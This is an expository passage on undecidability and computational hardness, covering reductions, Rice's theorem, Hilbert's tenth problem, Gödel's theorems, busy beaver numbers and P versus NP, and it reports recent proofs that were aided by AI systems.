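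Many programs stop or repeat long before they reach the limit, but some do not. For example, two 300-bit machines could count up from 0 through every possible value, after which one stops and the other goes back to 0 and starts again. Anyone who only watches them run will see no difference for 2³⁰⁰ − 1 steps. Someone who reads their instructions can tell them apart immediately. Termination provers, which are programs that try to prove that other programs stop, also work from the instructions. The 10⁶⁴ years is the time needed to check by running the machine, and a particular program may have a much shorter proof.

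## How one unsolvable problem makes others unsolvable

Most proofs that a problem is undecidable start from a problem already known to be undecidable, usually the halting problem, and reduce it to the new one, rather than using a new diagonal argument. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an algorithm that converts every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone with an algorithm for B could then solve A by converting each instance and running the algorithm on the result. So if A is undecidable, B is too.

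To show that a new problem is undecidable, one has to translate a known undecidable problem into it. Translating the new problem into the undecidable one is an easy mistake to make, and it does not show that the new problem is undecidable. For example, "Is n even?" can be turned into a halting question by writing a program that stops if n is even and loops forever if n is odd. A perfect halting checker would then determine whether n is even, but so would checking n's last digit. The translation shows only that the halting problem is at least as hard as telling even numbers from odd ones.

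### Does a program ever print a given word?

Turing's printing problem, asked about a word such as "heron" instead of a single symbol, makes a simple example. To translate the halting problem into it, take any program p and input x, and write a new program:

```
q:
    run p on x, hiding anything it prints
    print "heron"
```

Given a program p and an input x, let q be a program whose first line runs p on x and hides anything p prints, and whose second line prints "heron". Program q reaches its second line only if p stops on x, so it prints "heron" exactly when p stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program prints "heron" would therefore solve the halting problem. The first line has to hide p's output because p might otherwise print "heron" itself and then run for ever.

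The translation only pastes the text of p and x into a template, so it finishes quickly even if q would run for ever, and it doesn't require anyone to know whether p stops. Replacing the second line with "output 13" gives the proof for the toy example, in which a program is unsafe if it outputs 13 on at least one input.

### Rice's theorem

The same kind of argument works for almost any question about what a program computes. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation and published it in 1953. The function that a program computes assigns to each input the program's output, or nothing if the program runs forever on that input. A property of programs is semantic if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Rice's theorem is that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide which programs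 have it.

To prove it, consider a program that runs for ever on every input, and suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, the proof works with the opposite property instead, since a checker for either is a checker for both.) Some program g has the property. For any program p and input x, write:

```
r(y):
    run p on x, ignoring the result
    return g(y)
```

If p stops on x, then r computes the same function as g, so r has the property. If p runs forever on x, then r never returns anything, whatever y is. It therefore computes the same function as the program that always runs forever, so it lacks the property. A checker for the property could thus be used to determine whether p stops on x, which no algorithm can do for every p and x.

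The argument needs both conditions of the theorem. If every program had the property, or none did, whether r had it would not depend on whether p stops. And r is longer and slower than g, so if the property depended on length or speed, r might lack it even when p stops.

| Property | Semantic? | Some programs have it and some lack it? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes addition | yes | yes | no |
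| Has fewer than 100 lines | no | yes | yes |
| Stops within 1,000 steps on input 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Stops on input 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Solves the halting problem | yes | no | yes |

Adding blank lines to a program changes its length but not the function it computes, and a checker can count the lines. Stopping within 1,000 steps on input 5 is not a semantic property, even though it concerns how the program runs, because a programmer can add 1,000 useless steps without changing any output. A checker can run the program on input 5 for 1,000 steps and see whether it has stopped. Without the step limit, the question is undecidable. The property in the last row, solving the halting problem, is decidable because no program has it, so a checker that always answers "no" is right.

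A small change of wording can turn a syntactic property into a semantic one. "Some program with fewer than 100 lines computes the same function as this one" is semantic. If a line can hold at most 80 characters, there are only finitely many programs that short, so most functions need a longer program and Rice's theorem applies. Therefore, no algorithm can find the shortest equivalent of every program.

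Some properties that Rice's theorem does not cover are also undecidable, such as whether a program ever reaches its last line. This is not a semantic property, because adding a last line that the program never reaches can change the answer without changing what the program computes. To show that it is undecidable, take any program p and write a program q that runs p and then executes one last line. Since q reaches that line exactly when p stops, a method for deciding whether programs reach their last line would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

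### Contrived instances

The addition programs in Rice's proof first run an unrelated program on an unrelated input, and only then add. A reduction from the halting problem has to produce something like this, because each program it constructs must contain a full instance of the halting problem, and whether the program adds must depend on the answer to that instance. A checker could be right about every addition program anyone has written and still fail on these.

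Any program that checks whether other programs add correctly must fail on infinitely many of them. If it failed on only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers for those would make it a perfect checker, which the reduction shows is impossible. Infinitely many failures can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of two but only 20 among the first million whole numbers. The reduction does not determine how common a checker's failures are.

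Ordinary instances of an unsolvable problem can be hard too, not just the odd ones produced by translating another problem into it. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture has four lines and contains no unrelated program, but nobody knows whether it stops.

### Hilbert's tenth problem

Reductions also apply to problems that do not mention programs. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with integer coefficients whose solutions must be integers, whether positive, negative or zero. The equation 6x + 9y = 10 has none, because 3 divides the left side but not the right. Nobody knew whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 33 had a solution until 2019, when Andrew Booker found one in which all three numbers have 16 digits. In 1900 Hilbert asked, as the tenth of his 23 problems, for a method that would determine whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution.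 Trying all combinations of integers in turn will eventually find a solution if there is one, so the problem is semi-decidable.

In 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved that no general method can decide whether an equation has whole-number solutions if its unknowns may also appear as exponents. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich showed how to express exponents using polynomial equations alone. A method for polynomial equations with integer coefficients would therefore also work for equations with unknown exponents, so no such method exists.

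A set of integers is listable if some algorithm prints all its members and nothing else, even if the printing never ends. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich together proved that for every listable set there is a polynomial P(a, x₁, …, xₙ) with integer coefficients such that a belongs to the set exactly when P(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has a solution in integers x₁, …, xₙ. For example, the even numbers are the integers a for which a − 2x = 0 has an integer solution x.

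We can number all programs, each with its input. The numbers of those that stop form a listable set, because an algorithm can run all the programs side by side and print each one's number when it stops. So there is a single polynomial for this set, and putting a program's number in place of a gives an equation that has a solution exactly when that program stops. This reduces the halting problem to testing whether a Diophantine equation has a solution, so a general test would solve the halting problem.

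The reduction to Diophantine equations produces equations that encode the run of a computer program, so they are as contrived as the programs in Rice's proof. Quanta Magazine (2025) therefore acknowledges that some algorithm might be able to assess most Diophantine equations.

### Which equations have a test

Many smaller classes of equations do have a test. If an equation has one unknown and a nonzero constant term, any integer solution must divide that term, which leaves finitely many candidates to try. If the constant term is 0, then x = 0 is a solution. Carl Ludwig Siegel found an algorithm in 1972 for equations of degree two with any number of unknowns.

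Degree four is already as hard as the whole problem. Consider x⁵ = y + 1. Introducing new unknowns u = x² and v = u² turns it into vx = y + 1, so three equations of degree two replace one of degree five. A sum of squares is 0 only if every term is 0, so these three can be combined into one:

(u − x²)² + (v − u²)² + (vx − y − 1)² = 0.

Every Diophantine equation can be rewritten as an equation of degree four that has an integer solution exactly when the original does. A general test for whether degree-four equations have integer solutions would therefore work for all Diophantine equations. The degree-three case has long been open.

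One can limit the number of unknowns instead of the degree. Matiyasevich showed that nine unknowns are enough for undecidability if solutions must be non-negative. Allowing negative integers makes the proof harder, because the equation then has to exclude unwanted negative values. In 1992 Zhi-Wei Sun found a general conversion from n non-negative unknowns to 2n + 2 integer unknowns, which turns nine into twenty. He later reduced this to eleven, and *Ten unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers* (Sun, 2026) reduced it to ten. An algorithm is known for one unknown, but the cases from two to nine remain open.

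### Other kinds of numbers

Allowing more numbers as solutions can make the problem easier. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that determines whether a polynomial equation has a solution in real numbers, which include √2 and π as well as fractions. Undecidability for integers therefore does not automatically imply undecidability for a larger set of numbers. The usual way to prove undecidability for the larger set is to find an equation that has a solution there exactly when a given number is an ordinary integer. Adding a copy of that equation for each unknown forces every unknown to be an integer, which translates the undecidable integer problem into a problem about the larger set.

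Mathematicians have now proved that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable for the ring of integers of every number field. A number field contains the fractions, one or more roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and every number that arithmetic produces from these. For example, the numbers a + b√2, with a and b fractions, form a number field. Its ring of integers, the counterpart of the whole numbers, consists of those with a and b whole. Earlier proofs covered only some number fields or assumed unproved conjectures. Koymans and Pagano (2024), in *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics*, and Alpöge, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Rank stability in quadratic extensions and Hilbert's tenth problem*, independently proved the result for all number fields without such assumptions.

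Koymans and Pagano used elliptic curves, which are cubic equations whose solutions can be combined to give further solutions. Alpöge and his colleagues used higher-dimensional relatives of these curves. Both teams needed examples that gain no essentially new solutions when the number field grows, because the solutions then still carry information about the smaller field. *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields* (Pasten and Vidaux, 2026) lists one result in *Inventiones Mathematicae* for 2026 and the other in the first 2027 issue of the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society*.

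### Solutions in fractions

The problem of rational solutions, meaning solutions in fractions, is a much older open case, and it shows why the direction of a reduction matters. Writing each unknown as a/b, with b a positive integer, and multiplying out the denominators turns a question about rational solutions into one about integer solutions. (Setting b = 1 + s² + t² + u² + v² makes b positive and still allows every positive integer, since every non-negative integer is a sum of four squares.) A test for integer solutions would therefore also be a test for rational ones. But no test for integer solutions exists, so this translation leaves the rational problem open.

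The opposite translation needs an equation that has a rational solution exactly when a given fraction q is an integer. Mathematicians call such an equation a Diophantine definition of ℤ, the integers, in ℚ, the rational numbers. Julia Robinson defined the integers among the fractions in 1949, but her definition used "for every" as well as "there exists". An equation can express only that a solution exists, so her definition did not provide such an equation. In 2016 Jochen Koenigsmann found an equation that has a rational solution exactly when q is *not* an integer.

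In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers written by an AI model, including a proof that no algorithm decides whether equations have rational solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that the 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and that nobody had confirmed them. The proof also avoids defining ℤ in ℚ.

Other mathematicians soon found proofs that avoid the unconfirmed parts. *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?* (Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux, 2026) gave a short proof that assumes three standard conjectures. It credits the main strategy to Thanases Pheidas, whose paper from 2000 OpenAI's proof does not cite. *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ* (Bhargava and Burungale, 2026) then gave a proof inspired by OpenAI's that needs neither OpenAI's two unconfirmed results nor the three conjectures.

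The proof represents each integer n by the point on an elliptic curve that results from adding a fixed starting point to itself n times. Adding points adds the integers they represent. Multiplication is harder, but 2mn = (m + n)² − m² − n², so it is enough to express squaring. Most of the work is in finding equations that hold exactly when one point represents the square of the integer that another represents. Once equations can express addition and multiplication, the theorem from 1970 shows that they can express any condition on these integers that an algorithm can check.

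The points represent integers, but the proof still needs a way to determine whether a fraction q is an integer. Bhargava and Burungale use equations to describe very short intervals that each contain an integer. A non-integer q with denominator n in lowest terms is at least 1/n away from every integer. So if q lies in one of these intervals, and the interval is shorter than 1/n, q must be the integer in it. Another equation limits the size of n relative to the interval's length, which ensures that the interval is shorter than 1/n. Therefore, no algorithm decides whether equations of degree four have rational solutions, even when the number of unknowns is fixed at a certain value.

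Barry Mazur conjectured that the rational solutions of any system of polynomial equations, together with the points they come arbitrarily close to, form only finitely many connected pieces. Defining ℤ in ℚ by such a system would contradict this conjecture, because the solutions would form at least one separate piece for each integer.

Bhargava and Burungale's paper is a preprint. Pasten and Vidaux, who cite the proof under Burungale's name alone, wrote on 19 November 2026 that one can "safely assume" it is complete. Their judgement carries weight because they work on the same problem, but it came within weeks of the proof and does not replace a full review. As far as they knew, nobody had yet verified OpenAI's proof. It is very probably settled that no general test exists for the rational case.

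Number fields other than ℚ, such as the numbers a + b√2 where a and b are fractions, would still be unresolved. The theorems of 2024 and 2025 cover only their rings of integers. Pasten and Vidaux prove undecidability for fields generated by one square root if the abc conjecture holds in the field. This conjecture is an unproved statement about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. For other number fields, they also assume that a suitable elliptic curve exists.

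## Unsolvable in general, unprovable in a single case

Mathematicians use the word "undecidable" in two ways. A decision problem is undecidable if no algorithm correctly answers all of its infinitely many instances, as is the case for the halting problem. Logicians also call a single statement undecidable if a particular formal theory can neither prove nor refute it, though "independent" is a clearer word for this.

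A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is strong enough for nearly all of mathematics. The best-known statement independent of ZFC is the continuum hypothesis, which says that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction.

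### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Gödel published two theorems about the limits of formal theories in 1931. His first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to every theory that meets three conditions:

- An algorithm can list its axioms.
- It contains enough arithmetic to confirm the result of any finite calculation.
- It is consistent.

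For every such theory there is a statement about whole numbers that the theory can neither prove nor refute. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency. The second theorem requires the theory to have a little more arithmetic, enough to prove some basic facts about its own proofs. Peano arithmetic and ZFC both have enough.

A system that doesn't meet the incompleteness theorem's conditions can be complete. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found a complete set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication, so every statement in that language has a proof or a refutation. Taking every true statement about whole numbers as an axiom also gives a complete theory, but no algorithm can list its axioms. Popular accounts tend to leave the conditions out. In a 2026 column that SoylentNews reposted, Natalie Wolchover writes that "no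 formal system of mathematics" can ever be complete, without limiting the claim to systems that meet the conditions.

### A program that looks for a proof about itself

Defuse.ca's *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines* describes a program much like flip from which both theorems can be derived. Let T be any theory that meets the conditions.

```
seek(p):
    for each possible proof in T, one after another:
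        if it proves that p, given its own text, never stops:
            stop
```

When seek runs on its own text, it stops if and only if T contains a proof that it never stops. If T contained such a proof, seek would find it and stop. T would then also prove that seek stops, because a run that stops is a finite calculation, and so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore contains no such proof, so seek runs for ever and T cannot prove that it does.

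For the statement to be independent, T must also not prove that seek stops. A sound theory, one that proves only true statements, does not prove this. A theory that is merely consistent might, so Gödel's original theorem assumed a little more than consistency. Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a more elaborate statement.

The second theorem follows because this reasoning can be formalized in T. T proves that if T is consistent, then seek never stops. If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that seek never stops, which it can do only if it is inconsistent.

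Anyone who believes that T is consistent can conclude that seek never stops, and some well-known arguments that human minds surpass machines rely on this. Adding "T is consistent" to the axioms of T gives a stronger theory that also proves seek never stops. The stronger theory has its own version of seek, and it does not prove that this version never stops.

### Running a program while searching for a proof

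The undecidability of the halting problem also implies that any sound theory T whose axioms an algorithm can list fails to prove some true statements about programs. Suppose T could prove, for every program that runs for ever, that it does so. An algorithm could then decide whether any given program halts by alternating between running the program and searching through the proofs in T. Either the program would stop or the search would find a proof that it never does, and that proof would be correct because T is sound. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, there must be a program that runs for ever but that T cannot prove does so. There are infinitely many such programs, because if there were only finitely many, adding the missing facts to T as axioms would give a sound theory that covers every case, which the same argument rules out.

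The order of "for every" and "there exists" matters here as well. For every sound theory of this kind, there exists a program that never stops, although the theory cannot prove this. No single program has this property for all such theories, because one can always take the fact that it never stops as an axiom, though adding the axiom gives no reason to believe it.

A statement that a program never stops can be independent of Peano arithmetic, meaning neither provable nor refutable in it, only if the statement is true. If the program did stop, a record of its run could be turned into a proof in Peano arithmetic that it stops, which would refute the statement. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of Peano arithmetic would therefore prove the conjecture. In the toy example, where a program is unsafe if it outputs 13 on some input, a proof that a program's safety is independent of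 Peano arithmetic would likewise show that the program is safe.

The argument from the halting problem shows that T misses some programs, but not which ones. The program seek is one of them, but it has no practical use because it only searches for a proof about itself. T may also miss a useful program, but the theorem gives no reason to suspect any particular one.

### Which statements are independent

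A statement that one theory cannot prove may have an ordinary proof in another. Reuben Goodstein studied sequences that start with any whole number, written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Each step replaces the current base with the next whole number and then subtracts 1, so the base changes from 2 to 3, then from 3 to 4, and so on. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41 and 60. This sequence grows for an enormously long time, yet Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. His proof works in ZFC. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the theorem, although it can prove that any particular sequence reaches 0.

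Goodstein's theorem is an unusually natural example. Other independent statements encode a program that searches for contradictions. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) constructs a quantum system on a grid that is frustration-free exactly when a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC never finds one. A system is frustration-free if a single state minimises the energy of every local interaction. If ZFC is consistent, the constructed system is frustration-free, but ZFC cannot prove it. *Turing universality, computability, and incompleteness in hypergraph Turán theory* (2026) encodes a similar machine to obtain independent statements about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points.

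These constructions show that independence can occur in physics and combinatorics, but not that the questions physicists and combinatorialists usually ask are independent. Most open problems are open because nobody has found a proof. Nobody has shown, for example, that even Peano arithmetic, let alone ZFC, is too weak to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

### The busy beaver function

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined a function that no algorithm can compute in general, although people can work on individual values. It concerns Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, each started on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines stop and others run for ever. BB(n), the nth busy beaver number, is the largest number of steps that any of them takes before stopping. (Radó also counted the 1s left on the tape, and some writers use BB for that count.) There are finitely many n-state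 machines, so BB(n) is a definite whole number for every n.

On a computer with n bits of memory, a program that runs for more than 2ⁿ steps never stops. BB(n) is the same kind of limit for n-state Turing machines that start on a blank tape. An algorithm that computed BB(n) for every n would therefore decide which of these machines stop. That would solve the whole halting problem, because one can build any input into a machine's table of instructions. So BB is uncomputable. Any upper bound on BB(n) would work as well as the exact value, so no computable function is at least as large as BB(n) for every n.

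Each value of BB is still a number, so some program prints it. The difficulty is proving which number it is. By 1983 mathematicians had established that BB(1) = 1, BB(2) = 6, BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107.

### How BB(5) was settled

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, so BB(5) is at least that large. To prove equality, someone had to show that every other five-state machine either stops by then or never stops. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

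The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022, determined the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. A five-state machine has ten entries in its table, one for each combination of state and symbol, and each entry has 21 possible values. That makes 21¹⁰ machines, or about 16.7 trillion. Many of them behave identically. For example, if the first instruction is to move right and stay in the same state, the machine moves right forever, so the other nine entries make no difference. This one case covers nearly 800 billion machines.

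The proof avoids such repetition by starting with an empty table and filling in an entry only when a machine reaches it. It then tries every possible value for that entry, treating machines that differ only in the names of their states as the same machine. This reduces the number of machines to 181,385,789.

The collaborators then applied a series of "deciders", programs that classify a machine as halting, non-halting or unknown. A decider must never give a wrong answer, but it may leave a machine unknown, so the undecidability of the halting problem does not rule out such programs. Machines that halt were easy to identify because a computer can run 47 million steps quickly. For the others, most deciders look for a set of configurations, each consisting of the tape's contents, the head's position and the machine's state. The set must include the starting configuration and exclude any in which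 the machine halts, and no step may lead out of it. A machine with such a set never halts. The colouring argument for the chessboard is similar because it also uses a property that every permitted move preserves.

All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, so the collaborators wrote a separate proof for each. One of them, Skelet #1, eventually repeats a fixed pattern forever, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, which is too many to simulate one at a time.

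A contributor who uses the name mxdys wrote the whole argument in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Coq also checked that the enumeration missed no machine. A reader who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude to translate most of the proof into another proof assistant, Lean, and the translation was complete by 25 July, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). The translation makes it less likely that an undetected bug made Coq accept a flawed proof.

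Before this proof, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) cited the five-state case as a sign of how hard it would be to determine whether a superintelligent machine is harmful. It pointed to about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved to run for ever, and argued that a superintelligent machine, with far more states, would be harder to inspect. Three years later, every five-state machine had been proved either to halt or to run for ever, so the fact that the case was open in 2021 was not evidence that it was unsolvable.

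Alfonseca and colleagues noted that uncomputability does not prevent anyone from settling the question for a given n, but means that the method must become more complex without limit as n grows. This is correct, but it concerns settling the question for every n-state machine, including the hardest ones. Someone inspecting one system has to settle the question only for that system, and this can be easy even if the system is large. For example, it is easy for a machine with a million states that moves right a million times and then stops.

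### Six states

With just one more state, the number of steps becomes too large for ordinary notation. The expression 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that stops after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still lists this as the record in November 2026. This number is evaluated from the right, starting with 10↑↑8.10, which lies between a tower of eight tens and a tower of nine. The result is the number of tens in the next tower, and the value of that tower is the number of tens in the last one.

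No upper bound is known for the six-state busy beaver number, because some six-state machines have not been proved either to halt or to run forever. The list that mxdys maintains had 1,064 such machines in late July 2026, counting equivalent machines once, and 608 on 30 October. BusyBeaverWiki attributes part of this progress to AI systems that determine whether individual machines halt.

One of the remaining machines, Antihydra, turns a simple arithmetical question into a halting problem. It concerns a sequence that starts at 8, in which each even number x is followed by 3x/2 and each odd number x by (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Antihydra stops if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues treat odd and even numbers as equally likely and estimate the chance that it stops at about 1 in 10 to the power 224 million.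 They do not count this as a proof, and they warn that bad probabilistic models have led people to predict that machines would stop when those machines provably never do. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a similar rule and has remained unproved since the 1930s. Nobody has shown that Antihydra's behaviour is independent of any standard theory. Blanchard and colleagues, deliberately echoing Brady, predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

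### Where standard set theory stops

If ZFC is consistent, it cannot determine the value of BB(n) for large enough n. The proof uses a machine that goes through all possible proofs in ZFC and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never stops, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove that the machine never stops.

Suppose the machine has n states and set theory proves that BB(n) equals some number b. Set theory can also prove, by a finite calculation, that the machine is still running after b steps. It would then prove that the machine never stops, and therefore that set theory is consistent, which contradicts Gödel's theorem. The same holds for every larger n, because one can add states that the machine never uses.

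*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit example, a machine with 7,910 states. It relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. Stefan O'Rear soon reached 748 states with a machine that searches directly for a contradiction in set theory, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Four more improvements followed between 11 and 21 October 2026, some with help from ChatGPT. The smallest known machine now has 215 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* reports that Vladimir Reshetnikov found it and used Claude to write a formal proof in Rocq. These records are for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but that axiom doesn't affect which machines set theory can prove never stop.

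Set theory can therefore prove the value of BB(5) but not of BB(215), and no one knows where between them it first fails. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020), Aaronson conjectured that it fails at 20 states or fewer. After the 2025 record for six states, he wrote in a comment on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he ought to lower his guess.

The value of BB(215) is a definite number even though ZFC set theory cannot prove what it is. Aaronson stresses this distinction in *Busy Beaver Updates* and adds that ZFC can prove every true lower bound by running a suitable machine for that many steps. ZFC has no proof that no other machine runs longer before stopping, because that would require settling whether every machine of that size stops, including the one that searches for contradictions. Many other 215-state machines are easy to settle. If the first instruction is to move right and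 stay in the same state, a one-line proof shows that the machine never stops, whatever its other 214 states do.

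## Solvable in principle but too slow

Running a computer with finite memory to find out whether it will ever stop is too slow to be practical, but a faster method might exist. Showing that every method is slow requires a lower bound, a proof that any algorithm for the problem needs at least a certain number of steps on some inputs.

Sorting has a simple lower bound. Ten cards have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Suppose a program can learn about the cards only by comparing two at a time. Each comparison has two possible results, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 orders. Any such program therefore needs at least 22 comparisons for some orders, and 22 are enough.

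### A diagonal argument with a clock

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows at most as a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which says that with sufficiently more time, computers can solve more problems. The proof resembles the one about flip, the program that does the opposite of what a halting checker predicts, but it adds a clock:

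```
opposite(p):
    n = length of p
    run p on its own text for at most 2^n steps
    if p has answered "yes" by then:
        answer "no"
    otherwise:
        answer "yes"
```

This program always stops, so its answers define a decision problem that an algorithm can solve. Suppose another program, q, gives the same answers in polynomial time. Adding blank lines to q makes its text longer without changing its answers. Since 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every power of n, a long enough version of q finishes within 2ⁿ steps when run on its own text. Opposite then reverses q's answer on that text, so the two programs disagree. This contradicts the assumption, so no polynomial-time program solves the problem. Opposite solves it in about 2ⁿ steps, plus the time needed to imitate p and count its steps.

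Other time limits give similar results. For example, some problems are solvable in about n³ steps but not in about n². None of this depends on an unproved conjecture. The problem that opposite solves is as contrived as flip, but reductions can extend the result to more natural problems if the translation takes polynomial time.

### Chess on larger boards

Chess can be generalised to an n by n board, with one king on each side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. The decision problem is whether White can force a win from a given position. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, without the rule that ends a game after fifty moves with no capture or pawn move, every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to this one in polynomial time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so generalised chess has none either.

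This result does not apply to ordinary chess. An 8-by-8 board has finitely many positions, about 5 × 10⁴⁴ by John Tromp's estimate, so a program could in principle store the right answer for each one in a table. That table would be far too large to write down, but the theorem does not rule out a shorter program that plays perfectly. J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that draughts on n-by-n boards is as hard as generalised chess, but the ordinary 8-by-8 game turned out to be manageable. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play on that board leads to a draw.

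### P, NP and NP-completeness

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

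P is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, such as a list of the 300 friends, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that solves a problem can confirm the answer without a certificate. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same.

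Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not z", which must all hold. Stephen Cook in 1971 and, independently, Leonid Levin in 1973 proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability or a closely related problem in polynomial time. Their proofs rely on the fact that a computer checks each certificate in a limited number of steps, so the check fits in a table with a row for each step and a column for each cell of the machine's tape. Variables describe the table's contents, and clauses require each row to follow from the one above and the last row to accept. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some certificate passes the check.

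A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 problems are NP-complete, including finding groups of mutual friends. A formula can be translated into a friendship network with one person for each item in each clause, so "x or y or not z" produces three people. Two people are friends if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as x and "not x" would. If the formula has m clauses, a group of m mutual friends contains one item from each clause, and all these items can be true together. Such a group therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

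Researchers have since identified tens of thousands of NP-complete problems. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for all of them, and P would equal NP. If P ≠ NP, none of them has such an algorithm, so a proof that a problem is NP-complete shows that it is intractable only on that assumption. Generalised chess is intractable whether or not P equals NP.

### Is P different from NP?

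The P versus NP question was open in early December 2026, when Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed it as unsolved. The institute offers a million-dollar prize for an answer. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96%.

He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October that their AI models had refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, for some number c greater than 1, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula (satisfiability with at most three items per clause) with n variables in fewer than about cⁿ steps. An algorithm that beats this bound need not run in polynomial time. For example, 2 to the power √n grows more slowly than any such cⁿ but faster than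 every fixed power of n.

OpenAI published its proof with a version in the proof assistant Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to examine the proof with Ryan Williams. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they warned against taking their involvement as certification. The Lean check makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one.

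Many results about slow problems depend on assumptions of this kind. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow explained that researchers rely on them because they lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright, and he did not expect anyone to disprove them in the near future. One of his examples was edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one text into another. A stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that no algorithm computes edit distance in much less than n² steps for two texts of length n. If the original hypothesis is false, so is the stronger one, and this argument fails, but that does not by itself provide a faster algorithm for edit distance.

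In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Eight days later, Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle soon whether P equals NP.

### What a hardness result leaves open

Most lower bounds concern the worst case, the hardest instance of each size, so many other instances may be easy. For example, a fast algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas with at most two literals per clause.

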